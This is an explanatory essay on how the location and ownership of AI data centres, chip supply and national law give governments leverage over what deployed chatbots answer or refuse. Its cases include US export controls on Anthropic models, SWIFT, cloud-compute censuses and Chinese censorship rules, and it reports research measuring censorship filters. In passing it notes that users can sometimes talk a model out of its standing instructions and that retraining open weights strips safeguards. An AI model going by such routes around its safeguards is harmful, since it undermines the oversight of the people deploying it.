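# How the location of AI data centres gives states leverage over what deployed models say and refuse

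## How a state can reach a model through the servers that run it

The artificial intelligence (AI) model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, a company uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text well, then trains it further to shape how it responds to users. Very few users have a copy of the file. They type a request into an app, which sends it over the internet to a data centre, where chips run it through the weights and send back the answer. Engineers call this serving a model, and they call the chips and the buildings that house them AI compute.

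A cloud company from one country may run a model developed in a second country on servers in a third, called the hosting state. The law of its home state also binds each company, wherever its machines are. All these governments care, to varying degrees, about who may use a powerful model and what it tells people about elections, massacres or disputed borders. The question of which of them can act on those concerns became urgent in June 2026, when a letter from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to switch off two of its models for every user, as Michael Aaron Cody recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). A state's power over a model may come from the location of the servers, the nationality of the companies, the supply of chips, or a company's wish to sell in that state's market.

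Developers can also release a model's weights for anyone to download and run outside the provider's servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on proposals to restrict such models, describes free programs that run compressed versions on an ordinary computer, where a cloud company can't monitor them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, points out that retraining the weights is enough to remove a model's safeguards. But compression reduces quality somewhat, and the largest models still need data-centre chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the usual choice outside a few countries is between running a limited model locally and sending data to a provider abroad. Almost every state other than the United States and China therefore gets the most capable models through cloud services and programming interfaces, which let one company's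 software call another's model. Those two countries control about nine-tenths of the computing power behind such models.

### What decides the answer

Four things determine what a deployed model will answer, refuse, favour or leave out. They differ in who can change them and how long a change takes.

A model's behaviour is first shaped in training, when the developer chooses the texts it learns from and then rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others. What the model learns is stored in its weights and moves with them. Changing it requires the weights, spare chips and further training, which takes days at best and has a fair chance of making the model worse at something else.

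The provider writes standing instructions, which the software places before every user's request and users do not normally see. They may tell the model to answer in the user's language, to decline to recommend a candidate, or to call a territory by a particular name. An employee with the right permissions can edit them in minutes. The model usually follows them, but not always, and a persistent user can sometimes persuade it to ignore them.

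Filters, which engineers also call classifiers, are separate software around the model. One checks the request before the model receives it, another checks the answer before the user sees it, and either can block the text or replace it with a stock reply. Filters are dependable because they work regardless of what the model would have said, but they are also crude. A filter that looks for a forbidden name will block historians as well as activists.

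The last set of rules decides who may have an account, and so who gets an answer at all. They cover which countries the service accepts, what identification it asks for, and which organisations it turns away. Governments took a direct interest in these rules in 2026. In *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) described the US government controlling which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreeing to let officials screen the users of its own new models. Rules based on nationality are hard to apply precisely, because an email address does not reveal it. The June letter told Anthropic to shut out only foreign nationals, but Cody explains that the company shut out everybody because it could not sort users by nationality in real time.

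A refusal looks much the same to a user whether it comes from the model's training or from the service's instructions, filters or account rules. Because the effects of training stay with the weights, anyone can see what a service added by running the same open weights on a different server.

### A question asked in Nairobi

Suppose a user in Kenya asks a chatbot whether Western Sahara belongs to Morocco. The United States recognised Morocco's claim in 2020, while South Africa recognises the Sahrawi republic that contests it. Suppose also that a French company developed the chatbot, and that it runs in a South African data centre operated by an American cloud company.

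The request first crosses a Kenyan phone network. Kenya can order the network to block the service without help from abroad. The user would then get no answer rather than a different one.

The service checks the user's account at the data centre. The developer normally writes the account rules, so France could order the French company to change them, and so could the European Union, whose law binds it too. The United States could also forbid the American operator to carry the service for customers in a given country. An order to the developer reaches further than one to the operator. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that when the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the legal duty fell on the supplier, and businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment.

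Control over the request filter and the standing instructions depends on the contract between the two companies. In one common arrangement, the developer rents machines and runs its own software on them, while the operator supplies chips, power and a network connection. France could order the developer to add a line to the instructions, but the United States could only press the operator to put pressure on the developer. In the other common arrangement, the operator sells the model from its own catalogue, holds the weights under licence and puts its own filters around them. An American order to the operator would be enough to block the topic, and the French developer might learn of it from a complaint.

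The chips then compute the answer from the weights. The model was trained long before, probably in another building, and only a party that holds the weights can retrain it, which means the French developer and perhaps the American operator, if its licence allows. Whoever controls the first filter also controls a second, which checks the answer before the text goes back to Nairobi.

South Africa has done nothing so far, although the whole computation took place on its soil. It can send inspectors into the building. It can order the operator's local subsidiary to switch machines off, or seize them and try to copy what they hold. But the people who work on site replace disks and look after the cooling, and usually have no access to the instructions or the filters. To change the answer, South Africa would have to make somebody in France or the United States change it by threatening to shut the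 machines down. The developer could then serve Kenya from a data centre elsewhere, with a slight delay. Many hosting states are in this position. *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes governments across Latin America, Africa and much of Asia that supply the land and electricity while foreign firms keep the models and chips.

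Kenya's other option besides blocking is to tell the developer to change the answer or lose its Kenyan customers. The developer will weigh the demand against what those customers are worth.

In this section, "could order" means only that a state has authority over the person who would have to act. The state's law may or may not also let it dictate a chatbot's answers. An American official who tried to do so would soon face a First Amendment challenge.

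### Hubs and the states that control them

Political scientists had a theory of this kind of power before today's chatbots existed. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman in *International Security*, sets out to explain why some states can turn global economic networks against others. It argues against a liberal tradition, associated mainly with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, which holds that trade and communication make states depend on one another, so that coercion also hurts the state that uses it and power spreads out over time.

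Farrell and Newman's reply starts from the shape of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, companies or computers, and the ties between them. In most large networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have most of the ties. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, and this preference compounds. Many services also become more useful as more people join them, and firms at the centre learn faster because they handle more business. Hubs tend to last because a challenger needs a better product and must also persuade many users to switch together. Businesses build these structures to save money and win markets, and a government then finds that it has authority over something much of the world relies on.

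AI partly fits this account. A chatbot does not become much more useful to a Kenyan because a Brazilian has signed up, so the pull that keeps people on Facebook is weak here. Scale concentrates the industry, because training a leading model is very expensive and one set of weights can then serve millions. Farrell and Newman count increasing returns of this kind among the causes of concentration, and they named cloud companies as new hubs in 2019. Still, customers who stay because a product is good and cheap can leave more easily than those who stay because everyone else uses it.

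A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. This does harm because going round a hub is slow and expensive.

To exploit a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and where several states share the hubs, they have to act together. The state also needs domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction, which means a capable regulator, a statute that lets it give orders, and no law or strong norm that prevents it from doing so. A state's institutions can allow it to monitor a network but not to cut others off from it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States was in this position with the internet. American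 law obliged technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, and the National Security Agency copied traffic in bulk as it crossed American exchanges and cable landings. But Washington had committed itself to keeping online commerce free of government control, and it had few legal tools to make internet companies cut anyone off. The June 2026 order indicates that this restraint does not extend to AI models. For those, officials turned to export control law, which requires a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners.

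The article also distinguishes control of a hub from two older kinds of power. A state with a large market can set conditions on access to it, and a state that is another's only supplier of some good can pressure that customer. Control of a hub reaches further than either because it affects dealings between third countries that don't involve the controlling state.

### SWIFT

Their main example is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries the messages banks normally use to make payments to banks in other countries. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they worried about depending on a system that a New York bank was building. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries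 used it to exchange over 6.5 billion messages a year.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT complied in secret for years. In 1992 it had refused a request for its records from an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, arguing that it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. The American demand was especially hard to refuse because SWIFT kept a second data centre in Virginia that mirrored all its records.

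In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian institutions, including the central bank, over Iran's nuclear programme. That February, a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March, the European Union barred messaging services from dealing with the Iranian institutions on its list, and SWIFT had to comply because it is a Belgian company. Regaining access became one of Tehran's chief demands in the negotiations that followed.

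In 2018, after leaving the nuclear agreement, the United States wanted Iranian banks removed from SWIFT again. The European Union was opposed, but SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, while maintaining in public that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. These events, which Farrell and Newman describe, count against their suggestion that the United States might have struggled to get Iranian banks removed alone, against determined European opposition, because SWIFT has its main seat in Europe. The locations of SWIFT's servers in Virginia and its headquarters in Belgium do not explain the outcome. American sanctions frighten foreign firms largely because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States, and a company that angers the Treasury can lose far more than one building.

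### Whether targets can build their way out

When a state uses a hub against others, it gives them a reason to do without that hub. This is the main objection to treating the theory as a guide to lasting power, and Farrell and Newman raised it in their original article. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing began to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. After Western politicians talked of expelling Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia took an interest in payment systems with no central operator. Following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, Farrell and Newman thought the greatest danger to American power was that allies would defect, since European states already control some hubs and could plausibly build others.

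Farrell and Newman's first answer was that leaving a network is harder than it sounds, because states stay until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and the benefits of a hub are large. They went further in the essay *Chained to Globalization* (2019), arguing that governments had recognised the dangers of interdependence too late to reverse it, that the American and Chinese economies could not separate without chaos, and that the world could not be split into blocs.

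Since then they have partly accepted the objection. By 2025 they were writing that the United States was no longer the only power with chokepoints. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, chips and many other products, and it had learned to ration them. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, illustrates the leverage this gave China. In 2025 the European Union accepted high American tariffs in return for continued access to the US market. China, faced with similar demands, threatened to restrict its mineral exports and obtained lower tariffs and a narrower set of proposed export restrictions.

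Farrell was even more sceptical about AI. In a 2025 post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, titled *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he described a consensus in Washington that human-level AI was near, that whoever reached it first would win, and that control of advanced chips would decide the race. He doubted that such AI was close, and he suspected that future technologies are much harder to control than security officials believe. The first doubt looks weaker now. In a November 2026 essay, listed on the *Public Writing* page of Farrell's website, he and Cosma Shalizi acknowledge that AI agents have been solving major open problems in mathematics, to the discomfort of sceptics. His doubt about control does not depend on the first, and it is the one relevant to servers.

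The latest statement of their view, *The Chokepoint Trap* (2026), written with Yeling Tan for *Foreign Affairs*, is gloomier in another way. It argues that coercion does provoke a response, but part of that response is more coercion, as each side looks for a chokepoint of its own. Policymakers "used to ignore chokepoints", it begins, and now have trouble seeing anything else. Washington warns its allies against dependence on China while looking for ways to exploit their dependence on the United States, and Beijing does much the same in reverse.

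*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that chokepoint power depends on the cost of switching, on stockpiles, and on how long new capacity takes to build, as well as on market share. It adds that over longer periods restrictions encourage stockpiling, subsidies and parallel industries. A company can switch its software to a comparable model in days if one exists, but a new data centre takes a year or more, and a new chip industry much longer. Cody argues that Washington lifted the June 2026 order within three weeks because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible, but the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may instead have lifted them because it had won that concession.

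Substitutes also have to be independent of the hub they replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* observes that a second chip designer is little help if both designers use the same factory or cloud platform. Similarly, a ministry in Nairobi that switches from one American model to another protects itself against one company's decisions but hardly at all against the US government's.

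### From cutting off to changing the answer

Farrell and Newman describe how a government can use a network hub to watch traffic or cut off access, neither of which changes the content of the traffic. SWIFT either carried a payment instruction or didn't, and they describe no case in which a government made it rewrite one. A deployed model writes the messages its users receive, so a government with power over the model may want it to give different answers, which their theory has no term for.

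One way for a state to reach a model is to order the operator or the developer to add an instruction, install a filter, retrain the model or close certain accounts. The company must then obey or break the law. Both of Farrell and Newman's conditions apply here in a stricter form. The state needs authority over somebody who can make one of those changes, which ruled out South Africa in the Nairobi example, and it needs a legal power over what a model says. Many governments that can lawfully demand records or stop an export have no such power over speech.

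The other way is conditional access. The state controls something that the company or another government wants, such as entry to a market, a supply of chips, a government contract or the use of the model itself, and offers it in return for a change. The company or government may lawfully refuse, but it then loses what was offered. Drezner's definition of weaponized interdependence leaves room for such offers as well as for cutting off access. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) calls it a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". Economists have begun to model this bargaining. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites work by Clayton and colleagues on how a dominant state coordinates threats across many economic relationships to extract concessions. Governments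 already bargain this way over AI. The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions in return for a technology partnership, and *Sovereign by necessity?* predicts that other states will face similar terms, including limits on cooperation with China, security commitments and promises about whose products to buy.

Those conditions apply to a government's conduct, but a condition on a model's answers would work the same way. A country could impose one without having a data centre, provided it had customers the provider did not want to lose. Under Farrell and Newman's classification, this is market power, an older kind of power that does not depend on hubs. The two routes also overlap in practice, since a regulator can phrase a threat as an order and a company can obey a legally doubtful order because it fears losing its next contract.

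One way to tell whether a state's leverage comes from the location of servers is to imagine the same servers in another country with everything else unchanged. If SWIFT had kept no data centre in Virginia in 2001, it might have resisted the Treasury for longer, but in 2018 it would probably have dropped the Iranian banks wherever its servers were.

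## Where AI compute is and whose law reaches it

Applying the same test to AI models requires knowing how many AI chips are in each country and which companies run them. Cloud providers keep those numbers secret, so researchers work from what the providers publish for customers, mainly lists of the chips available to rent in each city.

### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) drew the first map of this kind in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they listed every cloud region offered by Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area, and a customer who rents machines has to choose one. The researchers recorded whether each region offered any of five Nvidia chips. They found three of the five, the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100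 from 2023.

The 187 regions were in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, had at least one of the chips. The United States, China and 15 other countries had the A100 or H100, which are suited to training models. The researchers call this group the Compute North. Another 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland, make up the Compute South. They had only the V100, which is slow for training but adequate for running a finished model. Every other country, from Kenya to Norway, is in the Compute Desert.

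China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22, but most of them offered only the oldest. Eight of the nine regions with the H100 were American, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Export controls explain China's shortage of newer chips but not why most other countries also had old ones. The ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed suggested that new chips may reach American sites first, and that providers see no point in copying their biggest clusters elsewhere because developers can send training jobs to the United States with little loss of performance. Distance matters more for running a model, since a voice assistant becomes irritating when the server is far away, which would explain why the older chips are spread more evenly.

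The researchers conclude from the split that a state in the Compute North could shape a model before anyone uses it by requiring an audit before training starts on its soil, while a state in the Compute South could only decide which models run locally. This probably overstates the leverage of most Compute North states, because a developer who dislikes the audit can train elsewhere. In 2023, the alternative with the best chips was nearly always the United States.

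The count gives a region with a few dozen chips the same weight as one with tens of thousands, a weakness its makers acknowledge. Their interviewees thought American regions held more chips of any given type. If so, the count understates the American lead. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips, clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves, and government supercomputers. Finland is placed in the Desert even though LUMI, a European supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.

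The map also went out of date quickly. The United Arab Emirates was in the Desert in 2023, but by June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, ranked it with the United States at the top of a table of the most competitive countries for data centres. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, now runs an automated version of the census that queries the providers' systems directly. This version can't measure how many chips a site has either, and it does not yet cover Huawei or Oracle. It sorts chips into four tiers and places the V100 among those fit for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. A country with nothing better than V100s could therefore still retrain a model whose weights are open.

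### Territory, operator and chips

The 2024 census treated a data centre as belonging to the country it stands in, but noted that the provider's nationality also matters. A follow-up paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), divides "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips.

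They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, and counted again at the end of 2024. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a trade-press report on the paper, they found 225 cloud regions. The 132 with AI chips were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training and nine had only chips suited to running models. South Africa was the only African country among the 33, and Brazil the only South American one. The earlier census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the later count probably used a stricter list of chips, and comparing the two counts is a poor way to measure change over time.

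The ranking changes considerably when it is based on the operator's nationality instead of the data centre's location. A New York Times article on the same data, reprinted in the NZ Herald, gives the figures by company.

| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run | Of those, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 | 63 |
| China | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| Europe | 27 (EU only) | 6 | not given |

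The European Union has as many AI cloud regions on its territory as the United States, but its companies operate very few. American companies run 63 regions abroad, which with the 26 on American soil makes 89. About two-thirds of the world's AI cloud regions are therefore within reach of American law through either location or operator, compared with a fifth through location alone. ITPro quotes the paper's conclusion that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres on their territory that are run by their own cloud companies. The paper notes that small local providers, which it did not count, may matter in their home markets.

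The list is even shorter for chips. Most chips in the census are Nvidia's, and even among the regions that Chinese companies run outside China, all but three use them. Only the United States clearly passes all three tests. China passes them to the extent that its companies have replaced Nvidia's chips with their own.

### The money in 775 projects

Counting regions ignores their size. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* by using the monetary value of data centre projects. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked every entry by hand, and found 775 projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and together worth about $360 billion. For each project, they looked for the operator, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it.

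American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of the value was 56 percent. Projects run by host-country operators accounted for 11 percent of the total value, and those run by Chinese companies for 5 percent, most of it inside China.

Investment value serves here as a rough substitute for computing power, because few projects publish the number of their chips. The prices of land, labour and imported equipment vary between countries, and large buyers get discounts, so a billion dollars doesn't buy the same computing power everywhere. The sample also includes planned projects, some of which will never open, and 12 percent of the entries had already run into delays, cancellations or similar trouble. The search may also have skewed the sample, because the researchers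 asked the tool for "sovereign compute projects", which would favour projects that governments like to announce.

A bigger problem is that the researchers could not identify the operator for 36 percent of the value. American companies operate about three-quarters of the rest, so the 48 percent figure for their share may well be too low. But Chinese projects get little publicity, which pushes the American share up. Richardson and colleagues republished the paper in July 2026 with the same figure, but its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest recent building programmes.

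The paper estimates that the United States could claim jurisdiction over roughly 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. The figure starts from a market research firm's estimate that 54 percent of capacity is on American soil and adds 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. If American companies also ran three-quarters of the unidentified projects, the total would be close to 90 percent. Both figures combine a share of capacity with a share of announced spending, so they support little beyond the general finding that American authority extends well past American territory.

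### Two laws over one building

Jurisdiction is a state's recognised authority to make and apply rules. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its citizens and companies when they act abroad. The American-run data centre in the Nairobi example therefore falls under both South African and American law.

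The best-known use of the nationality principle in cloud computing is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. American investigators had served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, and Microsoft refused because the emails were on a server in Dublin. An appeals court agreed with the company. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, and American providers must now hand over data under their control wherever they store it. *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay, reports that, as a result, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from American authorities.

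China's counterpart to the CLOUD Act is its National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, reads the duty as covering Chinese companies abroad, while Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, say more cautiously that the law "is thought to have comparable effects" to the American rules. The Chinese law imposes a general duty to help, whereas the CLOUD Act sets out a procedure that usually involves a judge and a named target, and a provider can contest an order in court.

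Both give a government information, an advantage that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. A warrant under the CLOUD Act could reach a chatbot service's stored conversations but could not change its answers. The 48 and 76 percent figures therefore measure how much computing power the United States could make some claim on, and for most of it the easiest claim to enforce is a claim to records.

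### A claim and actual control

Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim over a data centre from control of it. Several governments may claim legal authority over the same building, and whether a claim gives a government control depends on its power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states. The researchers expect the United States to have to negotiate its claims with hosting states, as it has over the CLOUD Act.

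Control also depends on what the operator does at the data centre, but their dataset does not distinguish operators by role. Its starting list of American operators includes Amazon, which runs the machines and the software that manages them, and Equinix, which mainly rents out space, power and connections for other companies' machines. An order to Amazon could stop a model within minutes. Equinix could be ordered to cut the power, but it normally has no access to its tenants' servers, so it could not read a chatbot's conversations or add a filter.

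A cloud company with full control can suspend an account from another continent, without anyone on site, and the customers notice at once. In December 2021 an accidental failure at one Amazon site in Virginia stopped robot vacuum cleaners, banking apps and warehouses across the eastern United States. In 2024 Lehdonvirta and colleagues called territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and one that all states have. That is right for shutting a site down, but for most other purposes, as in the Nairobi example, the company's home state is better placed to act.

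### Why the companies build where they do

By 2025 the same researchers had moved some way towards this view. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* takes up an argument by the political scientist Lars Gjesvik about undersea cables. National telephone companies used to build cables together and bring them ashore at a few points, such as Miami and Porthcurno in Cornwall, which gave power to whoever governed those places. Since about 2010 the big cloud companies have laid their own cables, and the landing points have spread out while ownership has become more concentrated. The hubs in such a network are companies, and the states that can exploit them are the companies' home states.

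Lehdonvirta and colleagues compare three explanations for why a country ends up with American or Chinese data centres. The companies may follow trade, the American and Chinese governments may push their own networks onto other countries, or host governments may choose the power they trust more.

Their evidence is a finer count, from October 2023, of availability zones, each roughly one to three linked data centres. Outside the United States and mainland China they found 316 zones in 37 places (they count Hong Kong separately), 219 of them American and 97 Chinese. They then fitted a logistic regression that models the logarithm of the odds that a zone is American as a weighted sum of four variables: the balance of the host country's imports between the two powers, the balance of its exports, its security ties, and any military dispute with either power since 1990.

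Imports, security cooperation and conflict made a detectable difference to whether a zone was American, but exports did not. If the odds that a zone is American are two to one, they rise to about three to one in a country whose imports lean one standard deviation more towards the United States. A similar shift towards security cooperation with Washington has a slightly smaller effect, and a similar shift towards conflict cuts the odds to about four to three. Trade alone accounted for a modest part of the variation between countries, and adding the security measures roughly doubled that share. Taiwan is the clearest case, since it imports far more from China than from the United States, yet all its zones were American.

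Countries in dispute with China have fewer Chinese data centres. The paper takes this as a sign that host governments choose whose data centres they host. It argues that if the great powers were using data centres to gain influence over their adversaries, these countries would have more of them. That is reasonable, but cloud companies may also avoid hostile countries for their own reasons, which would produce the same pattern. The paper concedes that its result on alliances fits American pressure as well as free choice. The sample is small, and when the analysis allowed each country its own baseline, the effects kept their direction but lost statistical significance. The record of disputes also stops in 2014.

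Commercial motives are easier to document. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay in opening costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million over its lifetime, so companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. A government that can offer a quick grid connection therefore has leverage before construction starts. Gjesvik argues that it has less afterwards, because a company with sites in dozens of countries doesn't depend on any one of them.

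### Hosting both

Some governments try to avoid choosing between American and Chinese cloud providers. In October 2023 every cloud zone in Malaysia belonged to a Chinese company. Malaysia now has data centres run by both Amazon and Alibaba, which Huynh describes as a deliberate hedge that lets customers move to the other country's cloud if the United States or China threatens to cut Malaysia off. The government reaffirmed that it was neutral on AI when both powers pressed it to pick one. Hosting both providers exposes Malaysia to two foreign legal systems, since the US CLOUD Act applies to Amazon's operations there and China's National Intelligence Law applies to Alibaba's. The European Union's proposed cloud law would instead keep foreign providers away from sensitive work, at a higher cost and with weaker services in the short run.

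However, a ministry that has built its systems around Amazon's software might need months to rebuild them on Alibaba's, and Alibaba would need enough idle chips to take the extra work. Using both clouds is also a weaker hedge against losing access to chips than against losing a cloud company, because nearly all the AI regions that Chinese companies run abroad use Nvidia chips bought before American controls tightened. If those in Malaysia do too, an American rule on chips or spare parts could affect both clouds.

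## Chatbots run from China and the filters on their servers

For China's own chatbots, one government holds most of the claims to authority that overlap in a Malaysian data centre. Chinese companies train the models, run them and offer them to Chinese users, so Beijing has authority over the people who write the instructions, maintain the filters and open the accounts. It has also published its requirements for them, including how long the list of forbidden words must be.

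### A duty owed to the mainland public

The main rules are China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity and friendship. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability or spreads false and harmful information.

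Article 9 of the Measures makes a provider responsible for the model's output as the producer of that content, even though no employee wrote it. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. The provider must also act against people who use the service for illegal activity, keep the records and report the activity. Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define the phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot open to the public plainly fits it.

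These duties do not depend on where the servers are. Article 2 applies the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The rules would therefore cover a company that ran a model in Singapore for customers in Chengdu, but not one that ran a model in Shanghai only for customers in Brazil, which would still be subject to other Chinese law.

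Article 20 covers the company in Singapore. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the regulator has the relevant authorities take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it with the Great Firewall, the system that controls internet traffic across China's border. China can do little else to a foreign company with no staff or sales in the country, which puts it in much the same position as Kenya in the earlier example. A company within China's reach faces warnings, orders to correct its service, suspension and, in serious cases, prosecution.

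### Ten thousand keywords

The Measures leave open how a company shows that its model complies. The details are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025). It grew out of a technical document that a standards committee published in February 2024, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that wants to register its chatbot has good reason to follow it. Baidu, DeepSeek, the cloud arms of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

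The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order and follow Article 4 closely. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest range from defamation and stolen trade secrets to unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

A company has to deal with these risks before, during and after training. It samples every source of training text and drops any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then tests the finished model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it refreshes every month, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company therefore can't reach 90 percent by putting a strict filter around a model that answers freely, without also training the model. A model that fails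 one question in ten still passes, so filters are left to catch the remaining failures.

For a separate test of refusals, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. Assessors draw at least 300 from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question about China would fail. The model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which is harder to train than refusal and less likely to be noticed by users.

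The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those category minimums add up to only 2,500, so companies have a lot of discretion over the rest. They must update the list at least once a week, which is fast enough to add a new scandal or nickname while people are still talking about it. The standard also requires them to screen what users type and to suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material.

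The 90 percent threshold is in the standard's main text, but the refusal rates and list sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". They therefore describe how an assessor would normally check a service and are not fixed legal limits. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published an English translation in May 2026, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

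### Five chatbots and 240 questions

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the filters on five Chinese chatbots for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a network security symposium in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they compiled 80 questions likely to trigger it, each in English and in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they put all 240 versions to each chatbot five times, with web search switched on. A program typed the questions into a browser at human speed and opened a new chat for each one. The researchers decrypted the traffic between their browser and the servers so they could compare what the servers sent with what appeared on the screen.

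The network traffic showed whether a filter had blocked an answer or the model itself had learned to refuse. A learned refusal arrives a few words at a time, like any other answer, while a filter leaves traces such as an error code or an answer that the server sent and the page then hid.

The researchers found blocking at three stages. Some filters blocked the question on arrival. Others acted around the web search, before the model had written anything. A third kind checked the answer as the model wrote it, so a user might see several sentences appear and then be replaced by a notice that the topic was out of scope. The table shows how many questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

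| Service (company) | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 | Total, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The filters that check users' questions hardly ever varied between runs. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese, along with a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June, the date of the killings. Baidu-Chat almost never blocked questions at this stage, but it often cut off a sensitive question a step later, when it was about to search the web.

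Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each stopped the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen stopped two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, yet usually answered those two in full when asked in Chinese. The paper does not explain the difference. Separate keyword lists for each language would produce this pattern, and so would a model whose Chinese answers on territory are already acceptable to the authorities.

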